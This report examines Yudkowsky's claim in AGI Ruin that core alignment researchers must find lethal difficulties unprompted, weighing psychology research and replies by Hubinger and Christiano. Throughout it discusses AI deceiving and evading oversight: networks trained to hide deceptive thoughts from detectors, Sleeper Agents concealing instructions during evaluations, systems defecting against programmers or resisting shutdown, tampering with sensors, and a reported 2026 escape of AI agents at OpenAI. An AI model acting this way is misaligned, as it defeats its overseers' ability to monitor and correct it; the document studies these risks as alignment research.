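# Finding Alignment Problems Unprompted as a Test of Research Competence

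## The 2022 claim and its setting

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, or at least not act against them. People in the field disagree about how hard the problem is and who is able to work on it. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the problem for about two decades, published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, 43 numbered points on why advanced AI would kill everyone on Earth. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) Near the end he wrote that reading the list could not make someone a core alignment researcher, and that a person must be able to write such a list unprompted to be one. This report calls this proposal the generation test.

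Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line. They write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, and they can only partly tell from those numbers what the finished system is aiming at. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) distinguish outer alignment, roughly choosing the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, getting any particular goal into it at all. They regard inner alignment as more basic, since a well-chosen goal is no use if developers cannot install it.

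Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published *The Problem*. He at first believed that an intelligence greater than ours would also be morally better. He later decided that he was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. MIRI (2025) describes its main work up to about 2022 as technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. By then Yudkowsky no longer expected that research to succeed. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022, in an ostensible April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. The list followed two months later.

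### How the list is built

Yudkowsky took two older ideas for granted. Orthogonality is the thesis that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the observation that the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, are useful for very different goals. He wrote that readers who did not see why both hold needed a different introduction.

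He also deliberately set a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some huge engineering task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and did not ask for proof of safety or a perfect match with human values. He did not call the problem impossible, and thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses humans at everything) in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work. He complained that they would have neither the textbook nor the hundred years of retries that went into it.

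Items 1 to 9 are strategic. Yudkowsky argues that AI will not stop at human ability, citing AlphaZero, a game-playing program that passed all human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. A mind far beyond ours could use any reasonable channel to the outside world to gain physical power. Declining to build one would not solve the problem, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving; two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. The leader therefore has to use its AI for something drastic enough to stop the rest, which Yudkowsky called a pivotal act, and an AI strong enough for that is strong enough to kill everyone. The argument depends most on item 3, which holds that the makers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" because a failure at that level would leave nobody to learn from it.

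Items 10 to 36 cover the technical difficulties. Six concern the shift from training a system while it is weak and safe to running it when it is strong and dangerous. Nine deal with outer and inner alignment, and another nine with the prospects for checking what a system is doing by examining the network's internals or its outputs. Three dismiss miscellaneous schemes, such as playing several superintelligences off against one another. Items 37 to 43 are about the people who study the technology.

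### Two of the difficulties

Item 27 concerns something like a lie detector. Suppose developers build a tool that reads a network's internal activity and raises a flag when the network seems to be planning to deceive them. The tool may be useful as an alarm. Now suppose they also train the network against it, penalizing every flag. The number of flags depends on how often the network has deceptive thoughts and how likely the detector is to catch each one. Suppose, for illustration, that the network has 100 deceptive thoughts in a test and the detector catches 90. Training can reduce the flags to 9 by cutting the thoughts to 10, or by leaving all 100 in place and changing their form until the detector catches only 9. The penalty is the same either way, so training pushes partly towards fewer deceptive thoughts and partly towards ones that are harder to detect. *The Problem* repeats the point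 that methods of this kind can drive dangerous thoughts "underground". Yudkowsky did not estimate the relative size of the two effects, which experiments could measure.

Item 24 describes two kinds of AI that developers could try to build. The first would want exactly what humanity would want on full reflection, and could then act without supervision. Yudkowsky thought human values were much too complicated to teach on a first try. The second would not share our values exactly but would be corrigible, meaning that it would let its makers correct it or shut it down. Item 23 illustrates why corrigibility is difficult with the line "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead", meaning that nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running.

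He used arithmetic to illustrate the difficulty of training for corrigibility. A system that has learned the general method of addition from many sums could be taught that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. It may well learn to give that answer on problems like the ones it practised. But the exception conflicts with the rest of arithmetic, where 222 + 223 is still 445 and twice 222 is still 444. The general method keeps leading the system to 444 by other routes, and the exception is more likely to fail the further a new problem is from the training examples. On this view, accepting shutdown is a similar exception to a system's general reasoning about how to get things done.

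The comparison works only if accepting shutdown conflicts with good practical reasoning as 555 conflicts with addition. Yudkowsky based this claim partly on MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept a shutdown without also trying to cause one. *The Problem* gives a related example from a real system. In May 2024 Anthropic altered its model Claude to treat every request as related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in some cases the model noticed the contradictions in its replies and tried to work round them. But the alteration was more like giving the model a false belief than a goal, so the example is more relevant to the arithmetic than to shutdown.

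Neither difficulty takes advanced mathematics to follow. An engineer who hears item 27 explained may well see why it is a problem in a minute or two. But Yudkowsky asked researchers to come up with item 27 themselves, by looking at the proposal to train against the detector before anyone had objected to it.

### What items 39 and 41 claim

In item 39 of his list, Yudkowsky wrote, "I figured this stuff out using the null string as input". The null string is a programmer's term for text with no characters, and he meant that nobody had given him the arguments. He found it hard to feel hopeful about getting real alignment work from people who had waited for someone else to persuade them. One commenter on the forum copy of the list thought this conflicted with Yudkowsky's earlier account of how he came to his views. The objection has some merit, since he began on the opposite side of the question.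 But he seems to have changed his mind while looking into the problem, which is closer to working it out unprompted than to being persuaded by someone else.

Item 41 is the stronger statement. Core research requires "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you", and that ability is what makes somebody a peer of the list's author. Between them the two items run together five claims:

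- (a) Core alignment research requires generation, the ability to find a difficulty that nobody has pointed out to you.
- (b) Reading the list does not give a person that ability.
- (c) Correcting the list takes the same ability as writing it.
- (d) Nobody else had written it.
- (e) So humanity has one person who can.

Claim (a) would matter most to anyone who hires or trains researchers. It is stronger in item 41, where it is a requirement, than in item 39, where it is a pessimistic forecast about a certain sort of person. Claim (b) could be true even if (a) were false, since a list of faults can inform people without teaching them to find faults. Claim (c) allows another way to show the ability. Yudkowsky granted that his list contained mistakes, so a person who found and repaired a new one would, by his own account, have done the same kind of work as he had.

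Claim (e) follows from (d) only with a further premise, that anyone able to write the list would have written it, since people leave documents unwritten for many reasons. Yudkowsky offered some support for this premise. He had been busy with other things for about five years, which left the job open to others. He was twenty-one years into the problem, and other effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) had begun to notice it seven years earlier. He concluded from still being the one to write the list that humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that". Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, two other alignment researchers, disputed this part of the argument in their replies. The wording also leaves unclear whether a researcher who could have written the list, but saw no point in doing so, would pass.

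Yudkowsky hedged these claims. He wrote that some of his analysis was "guaranteed" to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". He thought it possible that somebody else had all the knowledge and lacked only the skill to write it up comprehensively, but he was not particularly hopeful about this and would have counted it as a miracle. He also said that he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, so his claim to be the only one reads as a complaint at least as much as a boast.

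He did not know how to teach people to notice lethal difficulties unaided, an ability he called "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery". He guessed that it had to do with security mindset (the habit of asking how a system could fail before anyone shows that it does), with refusing to act out scripts, and with being able to work in a chaotic field. Even if the generation test correctly identifies who has the ability, it gives those who fail little to practise.

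### Why foresight should matter so much

The other items in the last part of the list supply the setting. In item 37, Yudkowsky wrote that optimistic newcomers in most fields learn caution from their own failures, but here the first major failure would kill the people who should have learned from it, so they have to adopt a veteran's pessimism in advance. In item 38 he judged that the field of AI safety was making no real progress, could not have recognised progress, and had filled up with people working on problems where they could appear to succeed. In item 40 he argued against hiring "geniuses" from other fields at $5 million apiece, because people who made their names where feedback is quick may do worse without it. He conceded that real talents had better odds than a random person, especially those still in their twenties who were interested and had done the reading. In item 42 he complained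 that nobody had a plan for survival in which he could not immediately point out gaping holes. According to item 43, a world that was going to survive would not rely on "one tired guy with health problems" to find lethal problems, and its key people would look for the flaws in their own plans.

Much of this depends on the first critical try. If the lethal problems stay hidden until then, somebody has to foresee them, and a researcher who notices only what experiments or colleagues have already shown is of limited help. If the problems appear earlier, in weaker systems and with time left to fix them, unprompted foresight is still useful, but a field could probably manage with less of it. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, takes roughly the second view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him arguing that developers can evolve their safeguards "incrementally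 with our models", and contrasts this with Yudkowsky's continuing fear that there is not enough time.

Item 13 of Yudkowsky's list contains a partial answer to Leike. In it, Yudkowsky considered a system that deliberately behaves well to deceive its developers. Knowing nothing else, he guessed that this problem would appear midway through the problems of superintelligence, so about half of them would appear only after it. Early forms of deception have since appeared in the laboratory. *The Problem* cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" work of January 2024, in which a model with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and calculated, incompetently, when to lie. Leike's side can say that researchers caught this while it was still harmless. By Yudkowsky's estimate, half the problems may still be to come, but the estimate rests on what he acknowledged was a guess about their order.

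### Where Yudkowsky and MIRI stand now

Yudkowsky has continued to make the argument to wider audiences. In a later TED talk, he said there was "nothing resembling a real engineering plan" for survival that he could critique, and he referred listeners to the list for his reasons (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

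MIRI has mostly stopped trying to solve the problem. In December 2025 it reported that it had shifted to raising the alarm and working out how governments could halt the race to superintelligence, and that it still supported only "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house. In 2026 it was issuing policy memos and running a news channel called AI StopWatch. A public campaign about extinction risk followed in November, which a forum note, *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), considered unlikely to convince newcomers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI over the summer and went on to hack other companies, and accuses OpenAI of admitting only part of this at the end of July.

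MIRI's judgment of the research field has hardly softened since 2022. Bensinger and colleagues, with Yudkowsky among them, write that AI companies and the research community are not approaching alignment in an effective and serious way. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Bensinger and colleagues argue that a well-funded crash programme would not help, because its organisers could not tell which solutions were safe. The organisers would already need the expertise to pick the right people from a crowd with strong incentives to oversell their own proposals, and the people they picked would have to be willing to reject every proposal at first. They write that "there just aren't enough experts in that class right now." This claim is milder than the one in item 41, since it allows for more than one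 such expert. It also concerns a different skill, judging other people's proposals, and does not require that the experts could have written the list.

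## Recognising a stated difficulty and finding an unstated one

Arguments about the generation test often run together several different things that a good researcher can do. Item 27 of the list, on training a network against a lie detector, gives an example of each:

- Recognising a stated difficulty. Someone tells an engineer that penalising the flags will also teach the network to hide its deceptive thoughts, and she sees that this is right.
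- Judging its weight. She works out how large the hiding effect is likely to be, and whether a better design would avoid it.
- Finding a difficulty with a cue. A colleague tells her only that something is wrong with the training plan, and she finds out what.
- Finding a difficulty without a cue. She reads the plan as its designers wrote it, with nobody suggesting that anything is wrong, and sees the fault.
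- Solving it. She devises a way to use the detector that does not teach the network to hide.

Recognition is the ability at the top of the list. A cue makes generation easier without stating the answer.

People who agree that a difficulty is real can still disagree widely about how serious it is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. He wrote that society had put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely. He also complained that Yudkowsky often objects to one particular implementation of an idea, when the question is whether later researchers, free to choose the details, could make any version of it work.

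A field that has to get alignment right on the first critical try needs people who can do all five things. Item 41 goes further and requires generation from every core researcher. The best argument for this is that people solving problems also need to find the faults in their own work. A researcher who designs a training method makes dozens of small choices a week, most of which colleagues never see. Each new design also brings faults that nobody has yet had a chance to state. Someone who could solve problems but not find them would have to stop after every step and wait for a critic. In item 43, Yudkowsky expected the key people to criticise their own work in this way. But a person who only found faults could still be very useful if the solvers listened.

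### A reader who accepts 18 difficulties and finds 4

Suppose two readers see a list of 20 real difficulties, and each accepts 18 of them. Working alone, the first would have found 4 and the second 16. Once both have read the list, a quiz on its contents would not show this difference.

Suppose 20 more difficulties exist that nobody has written down. She would accept 18 of these too if somebody stated them, but on her own she finds only 4, while the second reader finds 16. Reading has let her match the second reader on the listed difficulties, but she still trails on the unlisted ones, any of which could be fatal in Yudkowsky's view.

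This is the most defensible version of the claim in item 41, since it does not require that only Yudkowsky could have written the list or that every item on it is correct. But it assumes that reading 20 examples leaves her rate of finding new ones at 20 per cent, and training might change that rate.

It also leaves out other people. If several readers each find 20 per cent of the 20 difficulties, and each reader's misses are independent of the others', five of them will together find about 13 and ten will find about 18. It would take 24 such readers to have a nine-in-ten chance of finding all 20. Four people who each find 80 per cent would have about a 97 per cent chance, but one alone would have about a 1 per cent chance. So a field could perhaps manage with many mediocre finders, and even an excellent one should not work alone. But researchers who learned the subject from the same documents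 probably share many blind spots, so their misses would not be independent. If all 24 readers had the same blind spots, they would find only 4 difficulties between them.

### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have studied a similar gap in memory. *Memory and Self*, a review of the neuroscience, gives the usual definitions. Free recall is producing information without outside help, cued recall is producing it with a hint such as the first letter of a name, and recognition is picking out the right item from among others.

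Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, had people study a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. Each list contained one, two or four words from each of several categories. People were tested immediately afterwards, some with the category names in front of them and some without. Those with the names recalled more words. Their advantage was greater for longer lists and smaller when each category had more words. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words people failed to produce were still in their memories.

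The difference can be large. *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* compares a simulated network with people learning 12 words, and reports that items from the middle of the list are recalled about 20 to 30 per cent of the time in free recall and about 80 per cent of the time with a suitable cue. In an experiment discussed in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, though, people who saw one word of a pair produced its partner more often than they recognised the partner on its own. The proposed explanation is that the first word was a cue, and that people would have recognised the partner at least as often with the same cue. The amount of help people get seems to matter more than the type of test.

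People in these experiments had already studied the words. An engineer who overlooks item 27 has usually never learned it and would have to work the fault out from the plan. So the memory research supports only the claim that a person who readily accepts an answer may not have been able to produce it.

Readers may also be poor judges of what they would have found. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know an outcome, to think it was more likely than you would have thought beforehand. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) traces the work to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who in 1975 introduced tasks for studying the bias with short historical accounts. It describes the bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they had to learn. After reading a paragraph on item 27, a reader may find the point obvious and sincerely believe she would have thought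 of it.

In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 61 per cent under hindsight instructions and 50 per cent under foresight instructions. When people answered in hindsight first and then from a foresight perspective, their estimates fell from 59 to 49 per cent. People may be able to correct for much of the bias if asked to.

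*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues failed in 2025 with 431 Brazilians, finding an overall effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. A related experiment that Slovic and Fischhoff published in 1977, on how people judge scientific results, is closer to the case of someone reading the list. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that Chen and colleagues repeated it successfully with 608 people and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

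The same people can also show hindsight bias on one measure and its reverse on another. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, but their memories of what they had expected shifted towards what had happened. If this applies to arguments as well as events, someone who remembers half thinking of item 27 before reading it may be mistaken, and notes written beforehand would be better evidence.

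Research on creativity examines more directly how people find problems. Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched art students choose objects, arrange them and draw a still life, noting how much each student explored before settling on what to draw. They then followed the students into their careers. According to *Expertise in Musical Improvisation and Creativity*, which summarises the study, scores for divergent thinking (producing many varied ideas) did not correlate with later success as an artist, and measures of problem finding predicted it better. The important behaviour was exploring before, during and after solving the problem, which delays a solution and stops people from settling too early on an unoriginal problem.

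This evidence gives some support for treating problem finding as a separate ability. But an artist is free to decide what the problem is, whereas whether a training plan has a fatal fault doesn't depend on what the researcher finds interesting. A career in art also depends on taste and connections.

In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021) tested 90 sixth graders and found more overlap between the two abilities. On a verbal test of divergent thinking, problem finding correlated highly with flexibility (the range of different kinds of idea), and on a test using figures it correlated highly with originality. These correlations make a wholly separate skill less likely, but because they come from schoolchildren, they do not rule out a separate skill in adult specialists.

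The source of a problem may also matter. *How does problem-solving pedagogy affect creativity?*, a meta-analysis of teaching studies, found that creativity improved most when students worked on problems they had discovered themselves, and less when teaching materials guided them to the problem. It links the difference partly to motivation. The meta-analysis looked at creativity in general, so it only indirectly supports the view that reading a list of problems is poor preparation for finding new ones.

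### How empty the prompt has to be

A commenter doubted that Yudkowsky had really started from "the null string". The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had surely talked to people, and that one of his papers on the growth of machine intelligence relied on evidence from human evolution. Yudkowsky replied that he meant "Null string socially". He said he had been free to look at the world and had not needed anybody to nag him into his conclusions.

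When another commenter brought up his autobiographical essays, he amended the phrase to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs". He named Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler, Ed Regis, Vernor Vinge and Max More, who had all written about the far future of technology. He wrote that they could count as having told him that this was an important thing to look at, though they had not argued him out of anything.

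The amended claim is easier to believe. These writers gave him a subject and, as far as he reports, left him to find the difficulties. But the amendment also makes the test less clear-cut, since a candidate can have some help and still pass. The first commenter suggested asking how much discussion a person needs before reaching the right conclusion. On this scale, an ideal reasoner would need none, a pretty good researcher would need vague pointing in the right direction, and someone who wants a formal proof answering every conceivable counter-claim should probably not go into alignment. This scale fits the memory experiments better than a sharp line between prompted and unprompted work, because a category name is also only a vague pointer and it helps people a good deal.

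The same issue came up with *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and several colleagues, which Hubinger cited as an earlier source for many items on the list. The paper describes how training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the goal its makers intended. Such a system might behave well for as long as it expected its makers to modify it, and might watch for subtle signs that this threat had passed, including a good opportunity to act against them.

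One commenter thought the paper was great but remembered it as "prompted" instead of "written from scratch". They guessed that Yudkowsky saw it as making "demons" (an older informal name for these inner searchers) palatable enough to publish, and didn't feel he was learning anything new about intelligence.

This is one person's recollection and a guess about another person's reaction, and it leaves unclear what the prompt contained. If earlier conversations had only raised the subject, Hubinger and his colleagues were in much the same position as Yudkowsky after he had read Vinge and Moravec. If somebody had already described to them a network that hides a goal of its own, they were starting from a stated difficulty and working out when it arises and how it behaves, though they could still have found further difficulties on the way. It would be inconsistent to excuse Yudkowsky's influences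 and count a similar influence against Hubinger.

### Cases that the test handles badly

Item 13 of Yudkowsky's list is the guess that half the problems would appear only after deception. Christiano objected that the order of the problems does not much affect the overall chance of success, because if researchers fail to solve deception then everyone dies, and if they solve it they can go on to study the later problems. This objection may be a correction of the kind that Yudkowsky equated with writing the list. If Christiano is right, he has found a flaw that nobody pointed out to him, and he passes the test. But checking 43 numbered claims is a much smaller task than searching the whole future of AI for dangers, and someone who is good at catching overstated arguments might still be poor at noticing a danger that nobody has yet argued for.

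Adding an item after reading the list is a better sign. Yudkowsky invited people to name difficulties he had left out, and one reply offered five, including the claim that nobody can verify that a model is safe without access to its training process. Even good tools for reading the model's internals would not be enough, according to the reply, because a deceptive model could hide its deception cryptographically. The writer knew from the list and the invitation what kind of thing to look for, but neither contained this difficulty. It seems fair to call this generation with a weak cue. Restating item 27 for a different kind of detector would have been much less of an achievement, since the item already supplies the pattern.

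Yudkowsky answered that he had been trying to list more central difficulties than these, although he thought many people could benefit from reading 100 noncentral ones. The number of difficulties a person finds is clearly not enough to measure competence. Someone might find 100 faults in a plan, two of them fatal, and be unable to tell which two. She would be valuable alongside a colleague who could sort them by importance. But researchers disagree about which difficulties are central. Christiano thinks the selection of difficulties on the list mostly reflects Yudkowsky's intellectual focus. If so, an examiner with a different focus might dismiss a candidate's best finds as trivial.

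The test does worst with a person who solves a problem somebody else found. Suppose a mathematician who had never noticed a difficulty on her own produced the formula for corrigibility that MIRI had failed to find. By the wording of item 41, she would still not be a core alignment researcher, which is odd if the aim is to build an aligned AI. Yudkowsky could answer that her formula might contain faults she would not discover. That is a good reason for other people to check her work, if they can.

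### Whether checking is easier than finding

According to items 28 to 30 of the list, humans cannot check the plans of an AI much more capable than they are, because they cannot think through every option it considered or trace a plan's effects through a world they only partly understand. Christiano thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In research and development, he wrote, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims the same for academic research, including alignment research. He allows for exceptions elsewhere, such as encryption, which is easier to apply than to break.

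If Christiano and Leike are right, most researchers do not need to pass the generation test. A few people could propose difficulties and a larger group could confirm or reject them. AI systems could also propose some. Christiano expected that well before AI systems could double the pace of AI research, they would become somewhat useful for generating ideas, pointing out problems with those ideas and suggesting changes.

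*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking seems easier than generating because people think of a biased sample of problems. They often have in mind NP problems, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. For example, solving a set of equations may take a long time, while testing a proposed solution takes a moment. Since NP is defined by easy checking, these problems are not evidence that checking is easier in general. The post's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

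In the discussion under the post, one commenter answered that a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that does not obviously do so. The reply was that a dishonest supplier would look for programs that seem certain to stop but are not. The pessimistic side also argued that reviewing academic papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant death. The other side pointed out that nobody would feel competent to write a paper on those terms either.

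The disagreement was clearest over software security. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has correctly pointed out. One participant had looked at results from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. Another asked how this would help, since a program's owner wants to know that no holes remain, and repairing them one at a time does not tell her when she has finished.

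"Verification" can mean confirming a stated fault, which is recognition, or confirming that a plan has no fatal fault. The second task requires generation because the reviewer must search for unstated faults. Christiano's point is a good reason to divide the work of examining particular difficulties, but a weaker reason to let people who cannot find difficulties approve a finished plan.

Yudkowsky doubts that people in this field can reliably recognise a difficulty even when it is stated. He has argued that checking an answer is easy in most fields because people can try it and see whether it works, or because they understand what makes an answer good. But when he and Christiano disagree about alignment, he says, listeners cannot work out which of them is right. He has watched others accept arguments that would not fool him, and he supposes that a sufficiently smart AI could fool him too.

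How often a checker accepts spurious difficulties also matters. Suppose the reader who accepts 18 of 20 real difficulties also accepts 12 of 20 spurious ones. Then 12 of the 30 difficulties she passes on to her colleagues would be spurious, and they could spend years working on those.

This problem is probably more serious in some parts of the field than in others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. He adds that preparation can make checking much easier, as an answer key does in a mathematics competition. A speaker in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* says that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

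Item 27 is one of the easier cases. An engineer who doubts a colleague's warning about the lie detector can train a small network against such a detector and measure how much the network learns to hide. No one can test this way for a problem that would first appear in a system too dangerous to run, so the checker can only assess the argument. Whoever approves a plan under those conditions needs to be able to look for its faults herself, or have good evidence that several capable people with different blind spots have already looked.

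## Whether nobody else could have written the list

Nobody had published the same document as Yudkowsky before June 2022, but that is true of almost any document. That gap matters only if nobody else had published the ideas, or something comparable, either. The replies that disputed this also revealed a lot about why people in this field keep quiet.

### Hubinger's search for earlier versions

In a comment on the list, Hubinger called the complaint "ridiculously unfair" because anyone writing an overview of AI safety has to choose among a great many relevant thoughts, and different writers will choose differently. The arithmetic supports this, since if a field had 100 thoughts worth including, there would be about 2 × 10^27 ways to pick 36 of them. Hubinger added that many of the items answer particular bad plans, and that there are far too many bad plans for anyone to have rebutted them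 all in advance.

He then wrote that every core technical idea on the list had already appeared in work by himself, Christiano, or two other alignment researchers, Richard Ngo and Scott Garrabrant. He went through items 1 to 36 and named an earlier text for all except items 11 and 34, which he set aside as answers to bad plans. He also described item 4, on why the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, as an answer to a bad plan, but he found its content in Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*.

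By Hubinger's count, *Risks from Learned Optimization* covered seven items and parts of three more. He traced items 18 and 20, on why human feedback is unreliable for training, to a report from Christiano's research group, and items 12 and 35 to Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale*. He matched five items on inspecting a system, including the lie detector in item 27, to the research agenda *Acceptability Verification*.

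Some of the matches are loose. Hubinger wrote that items 5, 6 and 7 are "just the concept of competitiveness", which is roughly the requirement that a safe way of building AI work about as well as an unsafe one, so that developers have little reason to choose the unsafe one. Yudkowsky started from the same worry about careless rivals but concluded that the leading developer must carry out a pivotal act. Someone could easily accept the requirement and reject that conclusion. Another commenter thought Hubinger had been too dismissive of item 4, because it also makes the general point that when powerful actors all hold back, they delay the deadline but don't remove it.

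### Three items at random

Hubinger checked his own work on three randomly chosen items. He generated three random numbers between 1 and 36 and got 32, 34 and 15. He had already set item 34 aside, so he drew again and got 14. For each of the three items, he quoted the earlier passage he had in mind.

Item 14 concerns an AI that has a real option to kill and replace its programmers. Yudkowsky expected that this option might first arise only once AI was already fully dangerous. Hubinger matched the item to the passage in *Risks from Learned Optimization* on a deceptive system that waits for a good opportunity to "defect against its programmers". Both texts describe a system that behaves well until it has a real chance of winning.

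Yudkowsky also drew two conclusions that are not in the quoted passage. He expected that training against the behaviour in a toy setting would produce only local patches, which would almost certainly break inside a superintelligence. He also pointed out that the human operators, who are used to safe systems, would themselves be in an unfamiliar situation. A commenter who compared the two texts thought the ideas very similar and saw the paper's scenario as a sharp example of Yudkowsky's more general point, which seems fair.

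The match for item 15 is weaker. Yudkowsky argued that a fast gain in capability could break many of the properties alignment depends on, all at about the same time. His example was human evolution, in which people acquired contraception and much else in one quick burst and stopped serving the "goal" of leaving as many descendants as possible. Hubinger quoted Ngo on why AI might improve quickly. Ngo noted that several game-playing programs went rapidly from top amateur level to superhuman after a long development, and that AI systems may eventually do most AI research themselves. The commenter objected that Ngo had argued only for the speed and had not connected it to the difficulty of alignment. Ngo did warn that people would be less able to react, but a lack of time to react is a different problem from many safeguards failing together. While checking this item, Hubinger also found and corrected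 a link to the wrong part of Ngo's text.

The match for item 32 probably fails. Yudkowsky claimed that human words expose only the surface of human thought, so a system trained purely to imitate them would struggle to become powerful unless it contained "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", in which case it would no longer really be imitating human thinking. Hubinger quoted two passages from his *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. He wrote in one that a system might acquire agency just by imitating an actor that has it, such as a human, and in the other that imitating human language would likely be competitive for highly cognitive tasks, though not for fine motor control. The commenter replied that neither passage mentions the danger that imitation this good requires dangerous thinking inside the system. Hubinger had discussed the same subject but reached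 a more hopeful view.

He might have done better to set item 32 aside too. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant read the item as a warning against building pure imitators of humans, a line of research people discussed more in 2022 than they do now.

One match in the sample is good, one is partial and one is poor. Three items are too few to say much about the other 33. If 10 per cent of all Hubinger's matches were poor, a sample of three would include at least one poor match 27 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent were poor, it would include at most one about 22 per cent of the time. A poor match also doesn't prove that the idea was new, because the idea may appear in another text that Hubinger did not think of. His word "every" was probably too strong. But the critics did not show that much of the list was new either, and one who defended Yudkowsky's complaint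 agreed that the list did not seem to contain much unpublished material.

### Christiano's ten difficulties

Christiano answered item 41 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the list was mostly rhetoric or teaching, and that nobody should have expected other researchers to prioritize writing one. In his view, it mainly collected points people had made before, so it was mostly evidence about Yudkowsky as a writer. He also thought other people were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties.

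His example was a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), his own organisation, on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows even when they cannot check the answer. He said the report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. About half of these are also on Yudkowsky's list, including the danger that an AI will tamper with the sensors its makers use to judge it and the danger that it will learn the systematic errors of its human raters.

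Yudkowsky's list lacks a difficulty that ARC describes, which is that some harm takes years to show. Suppose developers stop judging an AI's plans in advance and reward it only for results that they have reliably observed. People could not recognise the consequences of many bad actions for a long time, and by then the world may be too complicated for them to tell whether those consequences are good or bad. An AI that does not understand what people would want in such cases will do this kind of damage, and competition will push developers into accepting it. Yudkowsky came closest to this in item 29, on the limits of inspecting an AI's output beforehand, but ARC's point is that waiting to see the consequences may not help either.

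Another problem concerns a method for making an AI honest. Developers worry that an AI will answer questions by working out what a human would say instead of reporting what it knows. If honest answers take less computation, developers could favour them by penalising the AI for taking a long time. This fails if the trained system searches for a procedure that produces answers and then runs it, instead of answering directly. Suppose a fast, honest procedure takes 1,000 steps to find and 10 to run, while a slow, dishonest one takes 400 steps to find and 100 to run. The honest procedure takes 1,010 steps in total and the dishonest one takes 500, so the penalty favours the dishonest one because it is much quicker to find.

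Christiano was judging his own organisation's work, but we can use his rough numbers to estimate how many difficulties there are in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If one document has 20 difficulties, another has 10, and they share 5, the same method gives an estimate of 20 × 10 / 5, or 40 difficulties. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, but Christiano and Yudkowsky have discussed these questions with each other, so the estimate is probably too low. On these figures, Yudkowsky's list contains at most half of the difficulties, and an equally able researcher could have listed a rather different half.

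### New items and frank statements

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders accepted most of this but said it missed his point. One took his main complaint to be that nobody else was discovering new elements to add to the list. On this view, earlier publications count for little if their writers were developing ideas they got from him, so how much they count depends on what "unprompted" means.

Yudkowsky's invitation to name difficulties missing from his list was a small test of whether anyone else could have written it. He offered "bonus points" for any he had not invented himself, and remarked that most people might not realise how much of the field was him "wearing various trenchcoats". Hubinger replied with five, including the cryptographic one, and said he had thought of them off the top of his head.

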